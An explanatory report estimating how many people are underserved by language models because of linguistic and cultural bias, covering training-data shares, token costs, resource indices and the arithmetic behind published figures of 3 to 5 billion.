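# How Many People Are Underserved by Culturally and Linguistically Biased Language Models

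## What does it mean for a language model to underserve someone?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people use them to ask about symptoms, draft letters, study for exams and write software. The models work best in English and a few other languages that are common on the web, and their answers reflect some outlooks more than others.

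Organisations' estimates of how many people are underserved differ widely. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) estimated that 3.4 billion people speak languages under-represented in current models. *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an interview from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), referred to about 5 billion people who do not speak English. Neither source states how badly a model must perform for someone before that person counts as underserved.

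### How a model learns from text

Training begins with a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Software splits this text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often parts of words. The model reads the start of a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model has learned spelling, grammar, facts and habits of argument. It learns Finnish case endings or the etiquette of a Lagos wedding only from what the text happens to contain and what carries over from similar languages.

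Training text contains very unequal amounts of each language. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a common source of it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models in 30 languages, reports that English makes up 41% of a 2026 snapshot of the archive, German 6% and Fijian 0.0001%, or roughly one Fijian page for every 400,000 in English. (The software that sorts pages by language probably misses some text in non-Latin scripts.) Speaker numbers explain only part of this. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, twice as many as Polish, but only about one two-hundredth of Polish's share of the archive. Tagalog is therefore a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, speech or labelled data for building and testing models, however many people speak it. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* makes the same point about poorer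 countries' languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

Common Crawl only approximates a given model's training data. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google do not publish the language make-up of their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates it by having models generate random text and sorting the output by language, on the assumption that output mirrors training data. By this estimate, English makes up a much larger share of the training data than of Common Crawl.

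Sanmi Koyejo, the computer scientist in the Stanford HAI interview, says rarity makes a model worse because models do well on tasks close to their training data and worse on tasks further from it. For example, a common English idiom appears in thousands of contexts, enough for a model to learn that the phrase is not literal. A similar phrase in a language with little text might appear only twice.

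Burkert and colleagues measured the effect by having 53 models translate English sentences into another language and back, then scoring how much of the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Across 29 languages, scores correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of web text. Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite its tiny share. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the carefully translated text and steady institutional funding that an official EU language attracts.

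When a language model performs poorly in a language, the main cause seems to be too little training text in that language rather than too much English, at least for small models. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the English share of the training data from 0% to 100%, and performance in the other languages held roughly steady until English passed about 40%.

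Outlooks can be rare in the same way. *Alignment Debt* (2025) cites studies that mapped Wikipedia articles by the places they describe and found that a large share cover North America and Western Europe, while very few cover much of Africa. Training on such text exposes a model to a great deal about how some people marry, mourn and argue about politics, and little about how others do, even if every page is in English.

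### How human ratings shape the answers

After this first stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this in a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model so that its answers would score higher.

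Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, including themselves, since they wrote the instructions. Those details date from 2022, but a model trained this way still depends on whoever writes the examples and ranks the answers.

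*Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on human feedback in Malaysia, argues that even diverse raters can produce a model with one dominant outlook if training combines their conflicting preferences into a single score. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer a secular answer and 40 prefer a religious one, the score will favour the secular answer. A model trained to maximise that score will tend to give that answer to everyone, including people who would prefer the religious one.

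The written examples may matter more than the rankings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed several openly available models through both stages and asked them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Learning from example answers largely set the models' positions. Later training on rankings rarely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets often took much the same position.

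A model ends up with default values, which are the positions its answers express when the prompt names no country, culture or point of view. In surveys, these values tend to be secular and individualist.

### Four ways of being underserved

Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) lists three complaints about the major models. They perform worse outside English, fit many cultures poorly, and are inaccessible to people in parts of the Global South. For counting, a slightly different division into the four problems below works better, because each needs its own kind of measurement. The people described below are invented, except for the woman in Malawi.

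A trader in Benin who speaks Fongbe and reads little French opens a voice assistant and finds that her language is unsupported. This problem is the easiest to count, because anyone can check the developer's list of supported languages. It is also the easiest to miscount, because the list shows only nominal coverage, meaning that the developer names the language as supported, whether or not anyone has tested how well the model performs in it. A language may also be supported in text but not in speech, which matters a good deal to someone who does not type.

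A language model can underserve people by accepting their language but working worse in it. A Gates Foundation report, described by Pollard (2026) in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, warns of a hypothetical case in which a pregnant woman in Malawi tells a health assistant that her water has broken, and the model translates this into English as having "thrown away water". The woman cannot see the mistake because the English sentence reads well. Detecting such failures requires tests in each language, and preferably in each dialect. The problem also affects widely used languages. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* reports school mathematics scores about 10 points lower in Russian than in English, although Russian is the second most common language in Common Crawl.

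A teacher in Cambodia builds a homework helper in Khmer and gets good answers from it, but she pays more than she would for the same service in English. Developers who build on a model usually pay by the token, and the software that splits text into tokens tends to split Khmer into smaller pieces. Burkert and colleagues found that Khmer uses 2.2 times as many tokens per character as English with Google's software, and that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with another provider's software as with Google's. Characters carry different amounts of meaning in different scripts, so a fairer measure is the token premium, which is the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English translation needs. Using more tokens also means less text fits into the model at once.

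Suppose a man in Texas who has lost his father types "I'm struggling with a loss", hoping for words that draw on his faith, and the model tells him that healing takes time. The prompt and the two kinds of reply, religious and secular, come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025). The man writes in English, the best-supported language, and pays no premium, yet the answer reflects values he does not share. A count based on language alone would class him as well served. Counting by country would not identify people like him either, because Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in preferred answers within each of the five countries they surveyed, including the United States.

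The same person often faces several of these problems. A nurse in northern Ethiopia, for example, might run a small advice service in Tigrinya for the women of her church. Tigrinya has some 10 million speakers but makes up only about 0.001% of Common Crawl, so the model's answers are likely to be poorer. It is also among the most expensive languages that Burkert and colleagues measured, with 3.4 times the English token count per character on Google's tokenizer and ten times or more on some others. When one of the women asks about grief or marriage, the model's advice may assume a secular view. There is some evidence that poorer answers and higher costs occur together. *AmchiBias* (2026), a study of bias in English and Konkani, cites work by Lundin and colleagues in which more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages.

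### A recipe for counting

Every headcount of underserved people involves the same choices, even where its authors do not spell them out. They choose a population, such as all speakers of a set of languages or all internet users. They choose a measure of service: a test score, a token premium, or, for values, a value distance, which is the numerical gap between a model's survey answers and those of a person or population. They set a service threshold, the level of quality, cost or fit below which a person counts as underserved. Then they add up the people below it and remove anyone they have counted twice. As a formula:

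N = sum over all groups g of (people in group g × share of g below the threshold)

Suppose researchers measure how well a model serves a person by counting how many of ten everyday requests it handles properly. One researcher counts the person as underserved if the model handles fewer than six properly, and another if it handles fewer than eight.

| Invented group | People | Share below 6 | Counted | Share below 8 | Counted |
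|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 5% | 5 million | 20% | 20 million |
| B | 50 million | 40% | 20 million | 80% | 40 million |
| C | 10 million | 90% | 9 million | 100% | 10 million |
| Total | 160 million | | 34 million | | 70 million |

Raising the threshold more than doubles the total, from 34 million to 70 million, even though the model gives everyone the same answers as before. Group C, which is served worst, falls from about a quarter of the total to about a seventh, because the stricter standard adds many people from large groups that are served fairly well on average.

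Researchers rarely know how service varies within a group. They usually have only one average score per language, so they must count either all of its speakers as underserved or none. Suppose the averages are 8.5 for group A, 6.2 for group B and 4 for group C. With a threshold of six, only group C is underserved, and the count is 10 million. With a threshold of eight, group B is included too, and the count rises to 60 million. Both counts are too low here, but with other numbers this method could just as easily give a count that is too high.

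The formula also assumes that the groups do not overlap. If 4 million people speak both B and C and fall below six in both languages, the 34 million in the table are only 30 million distinct people. Different kinds of underservice can overlap too. Suppose 34 million people are underserved on quality and 25 million on cost, with 15 million in both groups. Then 34 + 25 − 15 = 44 million are underserved in at least one way. Without the subtraction, the total would be 59 million, with people such as the Ethiopian nurse counted at least twice.

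Public documents often state thresholds in words rather than numbers. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the pledge behind the 3.4 billion figure, calls for AI to work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them". This aim is sensible and arguably closer to what people care about than any test score. But unless the threshold specifies which tasks matter and how often the model may fail at them, two careful researchers could apply it to the same data and get counts that differ by a very large number of people.

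### Offline and unwilling people

Many people get nothing from language models for reasons unrelated to language or values. The United Nations agency for digital technologies, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, use the internet in 2026 and that 2 billion do not. About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least seven in eight of those offline have a signal where they live. ITU says the remaining obstacles include prices and digital skills. A better Fongbe model would not by itself help someone who cannot afford a phone, and the Gates Foundation, in its pledge, treats electricity, connectivity and cheap devices as further problems to solve.

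This affects which population to count. In low-income countries, only 32% of people use the internet, so a count of all speakers of a language includes many who are offline and can't use a model. That count estimates how many people a model would serve poorly if everyone were connected, while a count of internet users estimates how many could be served poorly today. Both are useful, but the totals may differ by a factor of three in the poorest places. Even the number of people offline is uncertain, although it rests on a simple yes-or-no measure. ITU has just revised its 2025 estimate from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion.

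Some people have an internet connection and speak a language that models handle well, but don't want to use them. It would be odd to call these people underserved. Someone who tried a chatbot in her own language, got nonsense and gave up does belong in the count, but usage figures don't distinguish her from people who simply aren't interested. Telling them apart requires asking people why they don't use the models.

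Communities can also want tools that work in their language while objecting to the terms on which developers collect data. Koyejo describes how outsiders have long taken data from communities and given nothing back, and some communities now license their data so that contributors keep rights over it. The Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform that Pollard describes, lets communities upload recordings and texts on conditions they set. Developers may get as little data from a community that withholds it until such conditions are met as from one that rejects AI entirely, though only the first community wants the tools.

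## How many people speak languages with little training data?

Many estimates of the number of people underserved by language models start with speakers of low-resource languages. These estimates are based on how much data each language has rather than on tests of models. The amount of data is an imperfect guide to quality, since models score well in Maltese despite its limited data, but data figures are available for far more languages than test scores are.

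### Six classes of languages

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known method of sorting languages by how much data they have. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds software for human language.) The paper opens with two national languages, which its descriptions suggest are Dutch and Somali. Dutch has 29 million native speakers, 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in two catalogues of language datasets. Somali has 18 million native speakers but only 5,500 articles and two catalogue entries.

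Joshi and colleagues plot nearly 2,500 languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data each has. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added something a program can learn from, such as a translation or the correct answer to a question. The researchers count the datasets in the two catalogues to measure labelled data, and Wikipedia articles to measure unlabelled data, or plain text. Each dataset counts as one, whatever its size, because different tasks need very different amounts of data. A translation system might need millions of sentence pairs, while about 100,000 examples can be enough for a question-answering system.

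The languages fall into six classes, numbered 0 to 5. Class 0 languages have almost no data, labelled or unlabelled. Class 1 languages have some unlabelled text but hardly any labelled data, and class 2 languages have a small set of labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web but still too little labelled data. Class 4 languages have nearly as much unlabelled text as those in class 5, but less labelled data. The seven languages in class 5 have plenty of both.

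Article counts can mislead. Cebuano, a Philippine language, is in class 3, but a bot wrote most of its millions of Wikipedia articles.

The number of speakers in each class differs between the paper Joshi and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2020 and the revision they posted online in January 2021.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers, July 2020 | Speakers, January 2021 |
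|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Bora | 2,191 | 1.2 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 222 | 30 million | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 5.7 million | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.8 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 2.2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |

If "low-resource" means classes 0 to 2, the total is about 1.24 billion speakers in the proceedings version and 2.3 billion in the revision. Each class has the same number of languages in both versions, so the difference comes from the speaker figures. Class 1 rose from 30 million speakers to 1 billion and class 2 from 5.7 million to 300 million, while classes 3 and 4 together fell by 1.3 billion.

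The revised figures are more believable. India's 2011 census recorded about 50 million speakers of Bhojpuri, so a class that includes Bhojpuri can't have only 30 million. Similarly, another table in the paper puts Amharic, with 22 million speakers, and Swahili, with 18 million, in class 2. The revised text puts 15% of all speakers in class 0, but this seems to be an old figure, since it fits the July 2020 table, while the new table implies 13%.

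Later papers can cite either version as "Joshi et al., 2020", so readers cannot tell from the citation alone which speaker total an author used. A figure of 1.2 billion for class 0 indicates the proceedings version. This ambiguity does not affect papers that use only the classes, such as *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), which compares its own index of language resources with the Joshi et al. classes.

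The revised total rises from 2.3 billion to 3.4 billion if the threshold is moved to include class 3, which contains Indonesian and Bengali. The total also depends on whether second-language speakers are counted. The six classes add up to 7.5 billion speakers, close to the world's population at the time, so Joshi and colleagues probably counted most people once, under their first language. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, lists 57 million speakers of Amharic and between 71 and 106 million of Swahili. These figures are several times the older ones, probably in large part because they include second-language speakers.

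### A count from web pages

Common Crawl's language statistics are more recent and more relevant than Wikipedia's, since Wikipedia is only a small part of what current models learn from. According to Common Crawl's notes on Hugging Face, a program called CLD2 guesses the main language of each web page, and each language's percentage is its share of pages. A page with one line of text therefore counts as much as a page with a long essay. CLD2 can recognise up to three languages on a page, but the table counts only the first. It also knows only 160 languages, so thousands of others have no figure.

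Suppose the threshold is 0.1% of pages. The April 2026 crawl contained 2.19 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), so a language at the threshold would have about 2.2 million. The table below adds up the first-language speakers of six large languages below the threshold. Most of the page shares come from Burkert and colleagues, who used a March 2026 crawl. Those for Gujarati and Amharic come from an August 2026 crawl, as reported in Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated answer to a user's question.

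| Language | Share of pages | First-language speakers | Source of speaker figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.049% | 69 million | India's 2011 census |
| Gujarati | 0.013% | 55 million | India's 2011 census |
| Amharic | 0.005% | 22 million | Joshi and colleagues |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 21 million | Philippine census of 2000 |
| Assamese | 0.004% | 15 million | India's 2011 census |
| Nepali | 0.053% | 13 million | Nepal's 2021 census |
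| Total | | 195 million | |

The speaker figures are deliberately low. They leave out most speakers living abroad, most population growth since the older censuses, and everyone who learned the language later in life. Burkert and colleagues, who include second-language speakers, count about 80 million for Tagalog alone.

The total of 195 million covers only six languages, a small part of the list, so it is a lower bound and the true number is probably many times larger. India's census recorded seven other languages with between 30 and 85 million speakers each, not counting Hindi and Bengali. The two largest, Marathi and Telugu, would need about twice Tamil's share of the web to reach 0.1%. If all seven fall below 0.1%, as seems likely, India alone accounts for about 500 million people.

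Keenable puts the worldwide total at about 1.7 billion native speakers, across 122 language labels below 0.1%. This figure is plausible but rough. The software found traceable speaker figures for only seven of the 122 labels, which together account for about 114 million people. The rest comes from separate estimates that the page does not list.

Errors in identifying languages could move some languages across the 0.1% line. Because CLD2 probably undercounts non-Latin scripts, the shares for Tamil, Gujarati, Amharic, Assamese and Nepali may be too low. Amharic would still need about 20 times its recorded share to reach the line, but Tamil and Nepali would need only about twice theirs. Other programs also misidentify languages. In *CommonLID*, Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had people label web text in 109 languages, then tested eight language-identification systems on it. They found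 that earlier tests had overstated accuracy on web text for many languages.

Comparing a language's share of pages with its share of speakers may seem fairer, but it changes which languages count as short of data. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) makes this comparison for large languages. Arabic has 4.1% of the world's speakers but 0.7% of Common Crawl's pages, while English has 18.5% of speakers and 42.1% of pages. By this standard, Spanish and Chinese are also short of data, even though each has roughly 100 million pages or more in a crawl. Icelandic would no longer count as short of data, because although it falls under the 0.1% line along with Tamil, it has about 180 times as many pages per speaker.

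Total text is a better predictor of how well a model works in a language than pages per speaker, because a model needs roughly the same amount of text to learn a language whether 400,000 people speak it or 80 million. Pages per speaker is more useful for showing which communities are underrepresented on the web. Both measures are low for Yoruba. *AfrIFact* reports 239 megabytes of Yoruba in MADLAD, a large collection of web text, for some 46 million speakers. That is about five bytes, or a few letters, per speaker.

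African languages have little text in the collections that developers use. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that they make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a collection of web text that excludes English, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. Of Wikipedia's 341 active language editions, 53 are in African languages, and these contain less than 5% of all articles.

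### Most languages, but not most people

Counting low-resource languages often makes the problem look larger than counting their speakers does. In the revised table by Joshi and colleagues, class 0 contains 88% of the languages but 13% of the speakers. Its languages average under half a million speakers each, while those in class 5 average more than 350 million, nearly 800 times as many.

Massoud and Ahmadi offer the most detailed recent count of languages. Their index, ABAQUS, scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources they have in six areas. Three of these are the number of large text collections that include the language, multilingual models that list it, and benchmarks (standard tests) that cover it. The others are grammars, dictionaries and parallel data (sentences matched with their translations in another language).

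The score is a weighted average:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × mark over the six areas) / (sum of weights)

Models have a weight of 6, text collections and benchmarks 5 each, parallel data 4, and grammars and dictionaries 2 each, which makes 24 in all. For every area except parallel data, the mark is:

mark = ln(1 + number of resources) / ln(1 + maximum), up to a limit of 1

The maximum is the number of sources that Massoud and Ahmadi checked: nine text collections, eleven models and nine benchmarks. They set it at 30 for grammars and 20 for dictionaries. Because the scale is logarithmic, the first few resources matter most, so a language in only one of the nine text collections earns 30% of the marks for that area. The mark for parallel data combines the number of collections that include the language, the number of languages paired with it and the number of sentences.

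Suppose a hypothetical language appears in three text collections and two models and has five grammars and three dictionaries, but no benchmarks or parallel data. Its marks would be 0.60 for collections, 0.44 for models, 0.52 for grammars and 0.46 for dictionaries. Multiplying each mark by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 24 gives a score of about 32. With only the grammars and dictionaries, the language would score 8, and adding more of them could not raise its score above 17.

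By this measure, 73.6% of languages score below 10, and 44% score zero. Only 2.4% score above 50. Benchmarks are the scarcest resource, covering 210 languages, whereas 2,964 languages have at least one grammar. For most languages, nobody could check a developer's claim of support against any of the nine benchmarks.

The 73.6% figure is a poor guide to how many people lack good models, because it gives a language with 80 speakers the same weight as one with 80 million. Languages with more speakers do tend to score higher. Massoud and Ahmadi report a rank correlation of 0.456, which they call moderate (1 would mean that a language with more speakers always scored higher). Welsh and Basque score far above other languages of their size, which they attribute to institutions and communities that have worked on language technology.

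The index also shows that the older classes are partly out of date. Their order largely holds, since in 96% of comparisons between languages from different classes, the one from the higher class has the higher score. But class 0 languages now score anywhere from 0 to 60, and almost half have at least one digital resource, so treating them all as equally short of data would hide much of the variation. An ABAQUS score reflects whether resources exist but not how good they are. Massoud and Ahmadi therefore describe it as a measure of how well technology could serve a language, which may differ from how well technology serves it now.

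The way data is labelled can greatly distort a headcount. Malay scores just 24 in ABAQUS, although the index lists about 250 million speakers for it. That figure covers a wide range of related varieties, but developers usually label data from the same range as Indonesian, which has the eleventh-highest score. A researcher who counted everyone whose language scores below 25 would therefore add about 250 million people, many of whom can use the material labelled Indonesian. That addition is larger than the 195 million in the six-language table above.

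Malay is a macrolanguage, a single label that covers several distinct varieties. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, a chart of data and speakers, adds up the data for 30 varieties of Arabic and does the same for 19 varieties of Chinese. The combined figures match data to speakers better, but they hide how little text some varieties have, so the chart also shows the varieties separately.

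The term "low-resource" is too loose to base a count on. Massoud and Ahmadi used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers in the field's main archive, dating from 1963 to July 2026. They found the term, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, which had from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers each. Adding up all their speakers would give an enormous total with no clear meaning, partly because a language can have plenty of text and still lack data for a particular task, such as recognising speech.

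Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, try to separate large neglected languages from small ones. They compare each language's online presence with its vitality, which combines its number of first-language speakers with how securely communities pass it on. They class 27% of languages as "Invisible Giants", which have above-median vitality but below-median online presence. Javanese, for example, has 69 million speakers but a much smaller digital presence than Icelandic, which has 320,000.

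Most Invisible Giants must have fewer than a million native speakers. Khanna and Li put 27% of languages, or about 2,000, in this category, but only about 400 languages in the world have a million or more native speakers. The median language has several thousand, so a language can be well above average in vitality and still be quite small. The category is useful for finding neglected languages, but the 27% is a share of languages, not of people.

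Counting underserved people and counting unsupported languages also imply different priorities, so neither figure can replace the other. A good model for Marathi could reduce the number of underserved people by more than 80 million while reducing the number of unsupported languages by one. Good models for a thousand of the smallest languages would greatly reduce the number of unsupported languages but barely change the number of underserved people. Someone who wants to keep languages alive has reason to care about that second result.

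### Where developers put their effort

Data accumulates slowly, but developers could still be giving more attention to neglected languages. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this on Hugging Face. It counted the models and datasets for each of 6,003 languages, using archived copies of the site from every December between 2020 and 2025.

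Occhini and colleagues found that resources are extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.910. This measure of inequality is 0 when every language has the same amount and approaches 1 when one language has everything. A single multilingual model may list hundreds of languages and make them look better supplied than they are. When the researchers counted only resources that cover a single language, the coefficient rose to 0.966.

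They also ranked languages by number of models and fitted a curve of this form:

number of models at rank k = C / k^α

A larger α means the number of models falls more steeply with rank. For roughly the top 116 languages, α is 0.89, so the 20th-ranked language has about 46% fewer models than the 10th. For lower-ranked languages, α is 1.69, so the 400th has about 69% fewer than the 200th. Most languages in the top group are official languages of states or international bodies. Occhini and colleagues take this as evidence that schools, publishers and government offices help a language attract technology.

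As in ABAQUS, the number of speakers only partly explains how many models a language has. Among languages with at least one model, it accounts for about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both on a logarithmic scale. Occhini and colleagues call this link weak, although it is about as strong as one Massoud and Ahmadi call moderate. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models, while Chittagonian, spoken in Bangladesh, has about 13 million speakers and one model. Breton has as many models as Igbo, although Breton has about 200,000 speakers and Igbo has 31 million.

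Occhini and colleagues conclude that the gaps are widening exponentially. English has gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gain an average of about four each. This is good evidence that developers' effort remains concentrated, but weaker evidence that speakers of other languages are falling further behind. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that another English model adds little once there are thousands of good ones. The site also mostly omits the closed models behind products such as ChatGPT, which many people use. Burkert and colleagues, who tested models directly, found that the translation penalty for low-resource languages was shrinking with successive releases. Because one large multilingual model may help hundreds of languages, the gap in results can narrow even while effort becomes more unequal.

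The Cambridge team also built an index called EQUATE to identify languages for which new technology is feasible. It combines 29 features covering a language's existing AI resources, its digital infrastructure, and its speakers' social and economic conditions. The team surveyed experts to weight the features. They identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language technologies but appear to have the foundations for more, such as web text, parallel translations, and sometimes grammars or community archives. A high score means that development is practical, but Occhini and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether a community wants the technology.

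Of all these measures, only one in the Cambridge study turns the presence of models directly into a number of speakers. For each year t, it adds up the speakers of every language with at least one openly available conversational model:

S(t) = sum over all languages L of P(L) × M(L, t)

P(L) is the number of speakers of language L, and M(L, t) is 1 if the language has such a model in year t and 0 otherwise. Occhini and colleagues used the result to compare the spread of language models with that of mobile phones and personal computers. They found that coverage grew quickly from the start, without the slow early phase typical of other technologies. That comparison rests on only a few yearly figures, and the threshold for coverage is very low. If a single model is listed as supporting Hausa, every Hausa speaker counts as covered, even if the model barely works in Hausa.

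The formula also counts a person once for each covered language they speak, as Occhini and colleagues note, so anyone who speaks two covered languages counts twice. A matching count of speakers of uncovered languages would include people who can use a model in another language. If 10 million people speak Wolof, 4 million of them also speak French, and only French has a model, the count would be 10 million, although 4 million of those people could use the French model.

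## Where do the published figures of three to five billion people come from?

News stories and speeches about language and AI usually cite a single round number, most often between 3 and 5 billion people. The organisations that publish these numbers rarely explain how they counted.

The most prominent recent total comes from a commitment that 60 organisations announced on 21 September 2026. The Gates Foundation, which convened them, puts the number of people who speak languages under-represented in today's AI models at "an estimated 3.4 billion". Neither its announcement nor the commitment, which it published separately, lists those languages or shows how the estimate was derived. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), which signed the commitment, describes the same 3.4 billion people as at risk of exclusion from the next wave of technology. That is a stronger claim, since someone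 whose first language is under-represented may manage well enough in another.

CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that works on language technology for people in crises, estimates in an undated post that 3.7 billion people do not speak a major language. The post includes an infographic by CSA Research, a market research firm for the translation industry, but does not list the major languages. Another undated CLEAR Global page, *Starting 4 Billion Conversations with inclusive language technology*, gives a figure of 4 billion for a different group, people who speak a language that is under-represented online. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, also gives a figure of 4 billion, but for people whose native languages and local conditions AI represents poorly. It names five languages in which AI works well.

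Stanford HAI's figure of about 5 billion is the number of people who do not speak English. At the other extreme, Song, Cho and colleagues at the Korea AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) put speakers of languages other than the usual high-resource ones at just over 1.2 billion in *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (2026).

The World Bank's August 2026 analysis refers only to "billions" of people. Its author, the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler, plots each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses. Nearly half of the addresses are in English. A headcount would require a threshold for how few addresses per speaker are too few, and Mahler does not set one in the text.

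| Total | Counted by | Date | Population base | Languages treated as served | Threshold | Method published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1.2 billion | Song and colleagues | February 2026 | Not stated | "Typical high-resource" languages, no list | No number | No |
| 3.4 billion | Gates Foundation | September 2026 | Not stated | No list | Language under-represented in AI models, no number | No |
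| 3.7 billion | CLEAR Global | Undated | World population | "Major" languages, no list | Speaks no major language | No |
| 4 billion | CLEAR Global | Undated | World population | No list | Language under-represented online, no number | No |
| 4 billion | Center for Global Development | Undated | Not stated | English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese | Language and local conditions "not well represented", no number | No |
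| About 5 billion | Stanford HAI | May 2025 | Not stated | English | Does not speak English | No |
| "Billions" | World Bank | August 2026 | Not stated | No list | None | Compares speakers with web addresses, but gives no count |

### Testing the totals

Although the methods are missing, simple arithmetic can show which assumptions would produce each total.

The Stanford figure of 5 billion does not fit its own definition. The interview puts the number of English speakers at 1.52 billion. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025, so about 6.7 billion did not speak English. The 5 billion figure would be right if the world population were about 6.5 billion, as it was around 2005.

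The 5 billion may refer to internet users who don't speak English. ITU currently estimates that about 6.1 billion people were online in 2025. Subtracting all 1.52 billion English speakers leaves 4.6 billion, which rounds to 5. But when Stanford published the interview, ITU's latest estimate was 5.5 billion people online, which would leave only about 4 billion. The interview also doesn't link the figure to internet users.

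The figure is probably a loose approximation. It appears only in the summary under the headline, and another version of the article, Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* (2025), has a different summary without it. The interview's figure of 200 million Swahili speakers also looks high, at about twice the highest estimate in *AfrIFact*.

Even the corrected figure of 6.7 billion would not be a count of underserved people. It includes tens of millions of Germans who speak no English, although models work well in German. It also depends heavily on who counts as an English speaker. Microsoft puts native speakers at 5% of the world, or about 400 million people, so more than a billion of the 1.52 billion English speakers must have learned the language later. If only native speakers counted as served, the figure would rise to almost 8 billion.

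The other totals depend mainly on how many languages count as served. The revised table by Joshi and colleagues, which groups languages by how much data they have, gives rough figures. If only the seven languages with the most data count as served, 5.0 billion of the table's 7.5 billion speakers are left out. With the top 25 languages, 3.4 billion are left out, and with the top 53, 2.3 billion. So most of the range from 3 to 5 billion could come from disagreement over whether about 20 languages count as served. Even CODI's own count of the languages that dominate online content went from seven in September 2026 to about ten in its *Global Web* (2026), published that October.

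The Gates Foundation's figure of 3.4 billion matches this table's total when 25 languages count as served. The foundation may have used the table, but the match is weak evidence that it did, because a total chosen at random between 1 and 5 billion, rounded to the nearest 100 million, would match one of the table's five possible cut-offs about one time in eight. If the foundation did use the table, its estimate is out of date. The world has gained some 800 million people since the date of those speaker figures, and the 3.4 billion would include speakers of Indonesian, which Massoud and Ahmadi now rank among the best-resourced languages.

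CLEAR Global's 3.7 billion would also fit a list of about 25 languages, since the same table, scaled up to a world population of 8.2 billion, leaves 3.7 billion people outside the top 25. But the post's author estimates that about 45 languages have enough training data, and a list that long would leave out between 2.5 and 3.7 billion people. The definition should lower the total further, because it excludes Wolof speakers who also speak French, whom a count by first language would include. CLEAR Global may be using a shorter list of major languages, but nobody can check this without the list.

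The Center for Global Development's figure seems to mix two kinds of speaker. Its wording refers to native languages, and fewer than 3 billion people are native speakers of English, French, Spanish, Hindi or Chinese. That would leave more than 5 billion, not 4 billion. Counting everyone who has learned one of the five gives a different answer. In billions, commonly quoted estimates are about 1.5 for English, 1.2 for Mandarin Chinese, 0.6 each for Hindi and Spanish, and 0.3 for French:

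8.2 − (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 4.0

This matches the published total, but it double-counts served people who speak both Hindi and English, so the true remainder would be larger. The five languages may also be only examples, in which case 4 billion native speakers of other languages would be a reasonable total if the full list had somewhat more than seven languages.

The UNDP article's figure of 1.2 billion is almost certainly too low for the group it describes. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), the record of a grant to an African research group, puts the number of people who primarily speak African languages at 1 billion. India probably has another 500 million people whose first languages each make up less than 0.1% of web pages. These two groups total 1.5 billion, not counting speakers of Nepali or Quechua, which Song and colleagues give as examples of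 the problem.

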